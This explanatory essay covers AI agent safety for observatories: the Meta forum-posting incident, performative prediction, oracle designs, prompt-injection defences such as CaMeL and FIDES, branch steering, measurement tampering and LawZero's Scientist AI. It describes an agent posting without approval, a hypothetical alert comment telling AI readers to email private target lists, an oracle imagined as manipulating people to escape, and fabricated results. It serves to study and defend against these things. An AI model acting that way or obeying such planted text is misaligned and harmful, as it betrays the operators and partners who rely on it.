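In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta helped cause a serious security incident by answering a question. A software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical problem a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), which draws on the company's incident report, says the agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was partly wrong, and the colleague followed it. As a result, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to access, for almost two hours according to Futurism, or more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident the second-highest rating on its internal scale and says nobody mishandled user data.

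A spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". But posting on a forum is a write, and the engineer hadn't approved it. A command check that required the user to confirm every post would have held this one. It might not have prevented the exposure, though, because the engineer who had asked for the analysis could have read the advice, found it plausible and approved the post.

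The second half of the chain didn't require a fault in the agent's permissions. The colleague was allowed to change the settings, and the agent gave them the wrong change to make. Nik Kairinos, who heads an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." He sells products for this problem, but his description fits what happened. A system that only answers questions can have any effect its readers can produce, so the readers' permissions matter more than its own.

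Meta's spokesperson also said that the colleague knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by checking it. That is true, but relying on readers to check is a weak safeguard because people use such agents to avoid that work. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that other security issues contributed to the severity, so one person's trust was not solely to blame. CISA and its partners recommend that a plant put an AI system's recommendations through its existing review, like any other proposed change. At Meta, a second person responsible for access rights might have asked why the change opened so much data.

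### Predictions that change their own data

A system can give wrong advice, but even careful, honest answers can alter the thing they describe. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

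Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, z for one example with its outcome, ℓ(θ; z) for the model's error on that example, and D(θ) for the distribution of examples that results when people act on the model's predictions. The *performative risk* is the average error on that distribution:

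PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(θ; z)

θ appears twice. Changing the model changes the errors and also the examples on which the errors occur. Developers usually respond by retraining on whatever data the last model produced, over and over. Retraining ends at a *performatively stable* model, which is the best possible model for the data that it brings about itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process reaches such a point if the error function is smooth and curves upwards like a bowl, and if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. Without these conditions it may never settle.

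A classifier's predictions don't affect whether a star explodes, but they can determine which objects astronomers learn about. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier estimates the probability that each new object is a supernova, and ordinary software requests spectra of the 100 objects with the highest estimates each night. The developers retrain the classifier only on the objects that got spectra. Objects come in two colours, and before the system starts, only five red ones have spectra, and one of those five turned out to be a supernova.

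| | Blue objects | Red objects |
|---|---|---|
| New objects each night | 200 | 100 |
| True share of supernovae | 30% | 40% |
| Score at the start | 30% | 20% |
| Spectra requested each night | 100 | 0 |
| Score after 100 nights | 30% | 20% |

*Illustrative numbers for a classifier that chooses its own training data.*

Since 40% of red objects are supernovae, a sample of five would contain one or none about a third of the time, so the low starting score is ordinary bad luck. The score never improves, because every night the software requests 100 blue objects, finds about 30 supernovae, and retrains the classifier on data with no red objects in them. The model is performatively stable. The same telescope time would find ten more supernovae a night among the red objects. The model's record looks accurate, because it predicts 30 supernovae a night and finds about 30, but an astronomer who used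 the scores to estimate the total would get 80 a night when the true number is 100.

Bad luck in the other direction would have been harmless, because the loop corrects scores that are too high, though not those that are too low. If three of the first five red objects had been supernovae, the classifier would have scored red objects at 60%, the software would have requested them, and retraining would have brought the score down to about 40% within a night or two.

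The standard remedy is to take spectra of some objects that the classifier didn't pick. If the software sets aside ten requests a night for objects drawn at random, about a third of them will be red. After 30 nights, about 100 red objects have spectra, about 40 of them are supernovae, and the software ranks red above blue. With these numbers, the random requests don't reduce the number of supernovae found, since a random object is slightly more likely to be a supernova than a blue one. If only one object in a thousand were a supernova, nearly all ten spectra would be wasted every night, and the astronomers who lost the time would object.

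Performative risk is a doubtful goal for such a system. If the error is the squared difference between score and outcome, a correct score p has an average error of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for blue objects and 0.24 for red ones. The stuck classifier therefore has a lower performative risk than one that has learned the truth and requests red objects. Training that minimised performative risk directly would favour requesting spectra of objects whose nature was already obvious.

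Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. Suppose that the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody predicted anything, and that a prediction shifts its chance of heads by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. If a model first predicts 70%, the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Retraining the model to predict 75% raises the frequency to 76.25%, and further retraining settles at about 76.7%, where prediction and frequency agree. The model that minimises performative risk, the average error after the coin has responded to the prediction, instead predicts 90%, and the coin lands heads only 80% of the time. That prediction is a less accurate probability, but its average squared error is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because the exaggeration has made the coin more predictable.

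Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, develop methods for minimising performative risk directly, because stable models can be far from optimal. That makes sense for a decision-maker who wants the lowest loss and has a right to influence the outcome. An operator who wants a system to describe the world without changing it should prefer the stable model, with some random follow-up to catch what it misses. However, the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that methods that seek stability may favour models with less varied data and so increase bias, as happened with the red objects.

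### Short answers from a fixed list

Unlike the classifier in that example, the system that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* is trying to influence people. It is an *oracle*, an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They assume that it is extremely capable, that it wants to escape its confinement, and that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can choose its answers freely will find that answer and give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't claim that real systems are like this, but they reason that a design that is safe in the worst case is also safe in easier ones.

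Their simpler design limits the oracle to a list L of answers that people have judged harmless. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no". The oracle gets a reward that depends on how good its choice turned out to be. For the question of which stock will do best next week, they suggest

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where o is the answer, |L| is the length of the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen stock achieved. The best stock earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward has to depend on this one answer alone. An oracle that cared about its later rewards too could give a series of answers that were harmless singly and harmful together.

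The five-class classifier that sorts alerts for the broker ALeRCE already has a list of this sort. Its usefulness ends where the list does, because a new type of object has to go into one of the existing classes. The list doesn't stop answers from being performative either. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one:

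argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), over all o′ in L

A system's answer to "Which of these ten objects is a supernova?" doesn't change which object is one. But its answer to "Which of these ten will astronomers observe most this week?" can change the outcome, because astronomers may well observe whichever object it names. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

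Some answers are also hard to judge afterwards. If an oracle picks a research project and the oracle's owners fund it, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. An observatory would have to give a random target as much telescope time as the recommended one.

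The tightest restriction is on the length of the answer. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is harmless, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle could contribute half of a harmful message. This is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. A system that labels seven million alerts a night is sending a very long message in short pieces, and people can check only a few pieces before the next ones arrive.

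### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design puts no limit on length. It changes which answers earn a reward. Take the question of how many spectra astronomers will take of a certain object this week. If the system is rewarded for every accurate answer, it can do well by answering "40", because a number that large may send everyone to their telescopes. In the *counterfactual oracle*, ordinary software hides a small random share of the answers, say one in a hundred:

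- If the software hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic process waits until the week is over, counts the spectra and rewards the system for accuracy.
- If the software doesn't hide the answer, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is R = I_E × S(F, o). I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true number, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The system gains nothing by influencing readers, because any answer that is read gets zero reward. Its best strategy is to give the number it expects if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so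 the system has no incentive to influence it.

The drawback of this design is that people read a prediction about a world in which they didn't read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was hidden, the company earned a fixed profit P. If investors read it, the company earned 0.7P plus 0.6 times the prediction. The network learned the hidden case almost perfectly, but its error on the published predictions persisted. For a company with P = 6, it predicts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. To come true after publication, the prediction would have to be 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be correct only because publishing it raises the profit by three quarters, which is the influence the design is meant to remove.

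A system that warns people about risks should give the counterfactual answer, which is what would happen if nobody acted on the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. CISA and its partners use the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The useful prediction there is what will happen if nobody does any maintenance.

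But if the system is predicting generator failures, the operator can reward it for a hidden warning only by letting events run their course, so one predicted failure in a hundred would go ahead with nobody warned. The operator can't solve this by asking a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the first system could anticipate that and base its answer on a world in which people read the second answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world in which the system plans, so no real warning is lost. This requires a system whose planning model designers can specify and alter, which is hard to do with a neural network trained on examples.

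The system also learns slowly, because only hidden answers produce feedback. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions. Each question also needs an outcome that software can measure without human help. "Will this treatment work?" is suitable only if doctors give the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, compares the design with a familiar method. Like the ten random spectra a night in the supernova example, hidden answers let the system learn from cases that its own answers didn't select or alter.

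Armstrong later offered prizes for good questions to ask such oracles. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, he judged the best questions for this design to be those that ask what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. An observatory could ask how an expert would classify an object after an hour's study. An expert would then do that study for each hidden answer. With seven million alerts a night, this would take 70,000 expert hours a night if one answer in a hundred were hidden, or seven if one in a million were.

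Both designs assume that the system can affect the world only through its answer. The counterfactual design also assumes that the system pursues its reward. But training a network by rewarding certain behaviour may give it unintended tendencies, including in the 99 cases out of a hundred when people read its answers. The fixed list, like the Blanco scheduler's, limits the system's answers regardless of what it pursues.

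## Can the data lead the system out of its scope?

A one-way link stops an AI system from sending commands to a telescope, but the telescope's data can still change what the system does. The effect on a plain classifier is small, since even a very strange image can only produce one of the permitted labels. A language model is more exposed because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in the data can influence which tool it calls next. Each new source an operator connects also lets more people add text to the model's input.

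The data may contain an instruction, and the model may follow it. The data may also be false, as when a faulty camera shows a star where there is none. Or the system may alter the readings that people use to judge it, as a cooling system would if it blew cold air at the thermometer instead of cooling the room. These problems need different defences, and those against planted instructions are much more developed than the others.

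### Instructions in the data

The software developer Simon Willison says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term *prompt injection* for the problem of mixing trusted instructions with untrusted content. The software that runs the model joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the data into one input sequence, and models can't reliably rank the instructions in it by where they came from. Instructions on a web page to forward somebody's private data may therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

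Astronomers exchange a lot of text that machines now read. The General Coordinates Network (GCN) distributes brief, machine-generated Notices as well as Circulars, which people write in free prose. *Large Language Model-driven Analysis of General Coordinates Network (GCN) Circulars* (2025) counts more than 40,500 Circulars in 30 years. According to NASA's *GCN Circulars*, members of the community submit them by email or web form and can use them to request follow-up observations. *AI-Assisted Extraction of Follow-up Observations from GCN Circulars in Astro-COLIBRI* (2026) reports that the alert platform Astro-COLIBRI has begun using AI to extract observations from them. Few astronomers would want to sabotage a colleague's agent, but anyone who can post a Circular, or break into the account of someone who can, could include an instruction for such a model to read.

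Willison names three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An observatory's agent could easily acquire all three by reading a partner's unpublished observations, processing Circulars and sending email. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, but ways to send data out can be hard to spot. Even a request to load an image from a website can carry stolen text in its address. Removing one also doesn't prevent attacks other than theft, since an agent with no private data and no email could still follow a planted instruction to point the telescope at an empty patch of sky.

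Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, with partial success. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models more than 271,000 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the agent's full conversation, which real attackers usually can't. Even so, the lowest rate is too high for an agent that strangers can write to. If each of 500 attempts had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 92% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰).

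Filters that try to recognise attacks have the same weakness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that got past at least a dozen trained or filtering defences. Several research groups have therefore built defences meant to work even when a model follows an attacker's instruction.

### One alert and its comment

Suppose an alert reaches the observatories' follow-up agent with a position, a brightness and a free-text comment. A real GCN Notice from March 2023 has a similar form, with coordinates for a gamma-ray burst followed by comment lines, one of which reads "Bright hard burst in the GBM" (an instrument on the Fermi satellite).

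In this example, somebody has used the comment to tell any AI system that reads the alert to email the partners' unpublished target list to a certain address. The agent's job is to request a 120-second spectrum of every new object brighter than magnitude 19 (smaller magnitudes are brighter) and to email a short summary to the duty astronomer. The agent can read the unpublished list because it has to avoid targets that a partner has already claimed.

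An unprotected agent receives its job description and the whole alert as one text. If the model treats the comment as part of its job, it returns tool calls to read the list and email it. A simple command check might pass both calls, because the agent is allowed to read the list and send email.

An agent that accepts only numeric fields never receives the comment. Ordinary software reads the alert first. It accepts the position only if it consists of two numbers in the valid range and the brightness only if it is a number between, say, 5 and 30. It discards everything else, including any written instructions. This design would suit the Rubin Observatory's alerts, which the observatory's *Alert packets* (2026) describes as files of measurements. A technical note from LSST, the observatory's sky survey, explains that a schema defines the type of each field in these files, so software can tell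 which fields hold numbers.

An agent that reads only numbers will sometimes miss a comment that matters. Astronomers use Circulars to correct a classification or retract an event, so the agent would keep requesting spectra of an object its discoverers had already withdrawn. A compromise is to give the comment to a separate model that has no tools and can return only one of four answers: new detection, retraction, request for follow-up, or other. A planted instruction could still make this model choose the wrong answer, but a choice among four answers carries at most two bits, far too little to pass an email address to the agent.

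This protection comes from restricting each output field to numbers or fixed choices. A strict output format alone doesn't provide it. *Toward Autonomous Radio Follow-up of Multi-messenger Transients with RADAR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads Circulars and has to answer in a fixed data format, so that software can process the reply without manual editing. A text field in that format can still hold any sentence from the Circular.

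### Writing the plan before reading the data

An agent can also read the comment safely if the comment can't add any actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system on this principle in 2025, called CaMeL. It develops an earlier proposal of Willison's to divide the work between two models. With the example alert, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the astronomer's request and a description of the tools, but no alerts. It writes a short program: fetch the alert; if the magnitude is below 19, request a 120-second spectrum at its position; get a summary of the comment; email the summary to the duty astronomer.
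2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the position, the brightness and the comment as variables, and records for each value where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the values.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the comment to a second model, which has no tools. The summary inherits the comment's record.
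4. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the call, its inputs and their records, and either allows or refuses it.

The program has no step that reads the unpublished list, so the comment can't make the system read it. At worst, the comment could spoil the summary. The second model might write that the alert is worthless, or repeat the planted instruction to the duty astronomer, who would presumably ignore it.

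*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains why the system needs the records as well as the fixed plan. An attacker who can't change the program can still change the values in it. Suppose the astronomer had asked the agent to send the partners' list to the contact named in the alert. The plan would then correctly include emailing the list, but the comment would supply the address. A policy can refuse that call because the address came from an untrusted source or because its owner isn't allowed to read the list.

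Writing the plan in advance makes some tasks harder. The planning model has to know what form each tool's answer will take, so developers must document this. If an answer shows that another step is needed, the program can't add it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also found programs that carried on after a tool had returned data for the wrong period or machine, because they contained no check for this. An observatory's program could similarly request last night's image, receive an older one and classify it as new.

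### Labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, decides its steps one at a time instead of writing a whole program first. Its protection comes from labels on the data. One label records whether a value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another records who may read it. When the agent computes a value z from x and y, the software combines their labels:

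ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. A value computed from a trusted value and an untrusted one is untrusted. For secrecy, the software keeps only the readers allowed to see both values. If observatories A, B and C may read one set of measurements, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a plot that combines the two.

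Two policies use these labels. Under one, the agent may take a consequential action, such as booking a telescope, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. Under the other, it may send data only to recipients who are permitted to read it.

The labels soon become too strict if the model reads everything directly. Once an untrusted comment enters the conversation, all later decisions count as untrusted, so an observatory agent would be unable to request a spectrum after reading its first alert. Costa and colleagues found that a basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without labels and policies and 37.5% with them.

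FIDES avoids most of this loss by hiding untrusted values in variables. The model receives a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a second model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the answer to yes or no. The label then records that the answer is untrusted but carries only one bit, and a policy can let the agent act on it. An agent could use this method to learn whether a Circular retracts an event without reading the Circular.

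The guarantee covers direct flows of data, but somebody who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a secret from the agent's choices. Peters-Gill and colleagues report the related criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can keep a "trusted" label on a value that depends on an untrusted condition, such as a priority that the program raises only if the comment contains a certain word.

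Somebody also has to assign the first labels correctly. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but an observatory doesn't have a list of future attacks. It would have to identify the comment, the object's name and the text in the image file's header as untrusted on its own.

### What the protection costs

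In the FIDES tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. Peters-Gill and colleagues reran CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Both defences also made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks:

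| Defence | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES | o1 | 81% | 62% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 82% | 52% |

*AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. The CaMeL runs, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, used the multi-agent version and no policies on tool calls. The FIDES runs, by Costa and colleagues, enforced policies; the figures are averages over all 97 tasks.*

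The two sets of runs differ too much to compare the defences, but within each set the stronger model lost less. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. That may be because the benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, since people in the public competition could adapt their attacks and beat every model they tried.

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons like the one in this table because a careful operator would have a person approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions, while a protected agent needs approval only when a policy blocks a call. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without any approval. With the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them and avoid blocked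 calls.

PRUDENTIA also lets the agent ask a person to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. This is useful in astronomy because some instructions in data are legitimate. If a colleague's Circular asks for follow-up of ten objects, the duty astronomer can read and endorse it once instead of approving ten requests. But endorsement applies to the whole text, including any sentence the astronomer skipped, and someone tired of being asked may not read it carefully.

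### Passing text between agents

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a system made of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague by chat, and one entry in the database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the instruction as part of the request and added an email to an outside address.

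They prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in their tests succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the tasks instead of 73.2%.

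RevolIACT, the proposed array of gamma-ray telescopes with an AI agent at each station, would have the same weak point. If the central agent forwarded an alert to the stations and included the alert's comment in its order, each station's agent would receive that comment as an instruction from the central agent.

### A false brightness

Now suppose the comment is empty and the brightness is wrong. The object's real magnitude is 21, too faint for a useful 120-second spectrum, but the alert gives 16, which is 100 times too bright. The unprotected agent requests a spectrum, and so does the agent that accepts only numbers, since 16 is a valid number. The agent with a fixed plan does too, because its program requests a spectrum whenever the magnitude is below 19. Its records correctly show that the value came from the alert stream, but this doesn't block the request, because the agent would be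 useless if the policy didn't let alerts trigger observations.

The two-hour budget limits the waste to 60 such exposures a night. An error in the other direction is harder to limit. If the alert gives magnitude 21 for a supernova of magnitude 16, the agent requests nothing, so neither a command check nor a budget can catch the error.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the deliberate version of this problem *branch steering*. The attacker supplies false data, with no added instruction, to make the program take a harmful branch it already contains. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model has to allow for surprises such as pop-ups and missing buttons. The resulting programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. Each additional branch is another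 one that false data might select, and a telescope program can work with very few.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan gave little protection against such attacks, which succeeded 89.5% of the time against agents with a fixed plan and 94.4% against ordinary agents. Before the agent reads any data, their system COBRA also limits each branch of the plan, for example by setting which websites the agent may contact and which values it may submit. COBRA blocked every attack. On tasks without attacks, it succeeded 97% as often as the fixed-plan agent.

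The test counts an attack as successful only if the resulting action breaks the limits on that branch. At the telescope, those limits might be a position inside the survey area, an exposure of 120 seconds and one request per object. The false magnitude of 16 leads to a request that satisfies all three, so COBRA would let it through. COBRA also has a rule that would help, which requires any security-critical value to come from the user's request or from a source that the plan authorises. The observatories could accept an outside alert as grounds for a quick look but require their own measurement for a spectrum.

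### Checking one instrument against another

Before the agent spends 120 seconds on a spectrum, a small telescope could take a 30-second image of the same position. Ordinary software would reject the alert if the two magnitudes differed by more than their errors allow:

|m₁ − m₂| > 3 √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ their uncertainties. If both uncertainties are 0.1, the limit is about 0.42 magnitudes, and readings of 16 and 21 fail by a wide margin. The same rule would also reject some of the most urgent real events, because the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst can fade by more than a magnitude within minutes. For these, the software could check only whether the second image shows anything new at that position. Checking sixty false alerts would also use half an hour on the small telescope, though that is a smaller loss than two hours on the large one.

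If two instruments give conflicting readings, the software can detect a fault but can't identify which instrument caused it. With three readings, it can take the middle one, which a single faulty instrument can't push outside the range of the other two.

All of this depends on the instruments failing independently. Suppose each of two telescopes reports an object that isn't there in one case out of 100. If the errors are independent, both do so in one case out of 10,000. If a shared fault, such as a wrong entry in a common catalogue, also misleads both in one case out of 1,000, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two programs that analyse the same image share every fault in that image. A digital signature can prove which observatory sent an alert, but not that the readings are correct, because the software will also sign readings from a broken camera.

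Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks of this kind on their screen-reading agents. One compared the picture of a web page with the code behind it, and another had a second model review the first model's reading. They then found an attack that showed the limits of both checks. The picture and the code came from the same page, and the attacker controlled part of it, so the attacker could make them agree. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against false data for such agents to be probabilistic. An observatory has an advantage here, because a second telescope can check the sky itself, which a false entry in an alert stream doesn't change.

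### Readings that the system can change

Independent measurements are harder to arrange when the system being measured can affect the instruments. Suppose an agent controls the ventilation in a telescope's dome, and its operators judge it by a temperature sensor near one of the vents. The mirror has to match the temperature of the night air, but the agent could get a good score by cooling just the sensor. A second sensor beside another vent wouldn't help, because the agent could cool that one too. A sensor on the mirror would help, because the only easy way to get a good reading from it is to bring the mirror to the right temperature.

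Researchers call this *measurement tampering*. It can happen without an intention to deceive, because training that rewards good readings favours any behaviour that produces them. The incident reports that METR gathered from AI companies in 2026 include cases of fabricated results, which similarly mislead the people who rely on them.

Detecting tampering from the readings alone is difficult because successful tampering produces the same readings as real success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) lists the remaining work as building more and better benchmarks, training AI systems that act and measure their success more directly, and improving detection techniques. It describes much of this work as possible with the AI systems of 2023. This research is at an earlier stage than work on prompt injection, where researchers can already prove that certain attacks fail.

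An observatory can rely on simpler arrangements in the meantime. Least privilege applies to the evidence as well as to the telescope, so an agent whose score depends on a catalogue shouldn't be able to edit it. People can also check a random sample of the agent's results with an instrument it doesn't control. If one supernova label in 50 were false and astronomers took spectra of 100 randomly chosen supernovae, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one false label. The agent must not know in advance which labels they will check, or it could take care with only those.

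## Would a system built only to predict need fewer limits?

A system built only to predict would probably need fewer safeguards against deliberate overstepping, but nearly all the same limits on the actions its answers can trigger. Command checks, one-way links and data labels restrict what a system can do or read. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, also wants to remove the motive to overstep. It proposes to train a system that estimates how likely statements are and gains nothing from any particular outcome. Its researchers have published a mathematical argument that this training would rarely produce a dangerous system, but nobody has tested the argument's assumptions on a working system.

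### Tools and oracles

The idea is older than modern language models. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, criticised a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action scores best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with an explanation. Programmers can build the tool by leaving out the code that acts.

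Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle, which can only answer questions, might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky thought discussions of oracles were wrong to start by assuming a system with its own goals that people had to keep confined. Armstrong and O'Rourke's restricted answer lists and hidden answers are meant for such a system. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no goals and so no reason to trick anyone.

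LawZero's proposal is closer to Karnofsky's tool, but his method for building one doesn't work for a neural network. He assumed that programmers could separate the code that calculates from the code that acts. Developers don't write a neural network's calculations by hand, and training can give it a goal they never specified. So LawZero changes the training to make it unlikely that the system develops any preferences.

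### Facts and claims

Language models learn by predicting human text, much of it written by people pursuing their own goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training a model to imitate such text can give it human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then usually reward the model for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to please people.

LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, learns from much the same text in a different form. Before training, software converts every source into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a directly measured value, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named person or organisation said something, and where and when. The software treats anything that isn't clearly a factual observation as a communication act.

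Suppose an astronomer posts a Circular that identifies a new object as a supernova. The record would state that this astronomer wrote, on this date, that the object is a supernova, which is true even if the astronomer is wrong. The system must also consider "the object is a supernova" as a possible explanation for what the astronomer wrote, and use all its data to estimate the probability that this explanation is true. It can then learn from the text without assuming the text is true or imitating it.

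A planted instruction also has less effect. If the comment in an alert instructs AI systems to email a target list, the record contains only the fact that somebody wrote the instruction. The researchers expect this to give partial protection against prompt injection, but they don't claim the same for attacks on the labelling software.

Most of an observatory's own data would enter the system as facts, so the wording of each record matters. Suppose a camera reports that an object is five magnitudes brighter than on the previous night. Faults produce such a reading once in 1,000 nights, and objects of this type really brighten that much once in 10,000. If the record is "the camera reported magnitude 16", a system that reasons correctly gives a real brightening a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a second telescope with independent faults reports the same thing, the probability rises to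 about 99%. But if the record is "the object has magnitude 16", the system has to treat the reading as certain, even though it is probably a camera fault. The researchers recommend checking data quality to catch such mistakes, and making the system's answers more cautious where they are likely.

An alert from a partner observatory reports a measurement that the system didn't make itself. The cautious choice is to record it as a claim attributed to that observatory, because the system can then learn how often each observatory is wrong. LawZero hasn't yet written software that decides how to label such data, and its paper specifies only the requirements the labels must meet.

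### A probability as the only target

The trained system, called the Predictor, receives a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a number:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here D is the labelled data, P(y | x, D) is the probability a perfect reasoner would give to *y* after learning D and *x*, and Q is the network's approximation of that probability. The perfect reasoner starts with a very large collection of possible explanations of the world, giving more weight to simpler ones, and then shifts weight towards those that fit the data. No computer can do this exactly, so LawZero requires a training score that reaches zero only when Q matches P on every question. The network is trained to bring this score as close to zero as possible.

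A helper network, the Explainer, proposes statements that may be relevant to a question. To help predict whether a new point of light near the centre of a galaxy will fade steadily over two months, it might propose "the object is a supernova". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 70%, and puts the chance of steady fading at 95% if the statement is true and 20% if it is false. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 73%. The system can also return the intermediate steps, so an astronomer who disagrees with the 70% can see that figure and correct for it. A network might still hold beliefs that never appear in such statements, and the researchers say their design only partly solves this problem.

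LawZero calls the system honest because its answers depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the effects the answers will have. Such a system can still be wrong. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that it may also withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie.

That property depends on a rule that LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. Nothing in training may favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers. This excludes rewards for good outcomes and some ordinary engineering practices. Suppose the observatories trained five versions, used each for a month and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true. If some forecasts were about which objects astronomers would observe, a version whose forecasts astronomers tended to follow would have an advantage, even though nobody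 intended to reward influence. Comparing the five versions on archived nights avoids this.

The Predictor may still estimate the effects of its own answers, such as what will happen if a forecast is published, but the actual result is never used as a reward. If the observatories later record what happened, those records can be added as ordinary observations to a larger dataset for a later training run.

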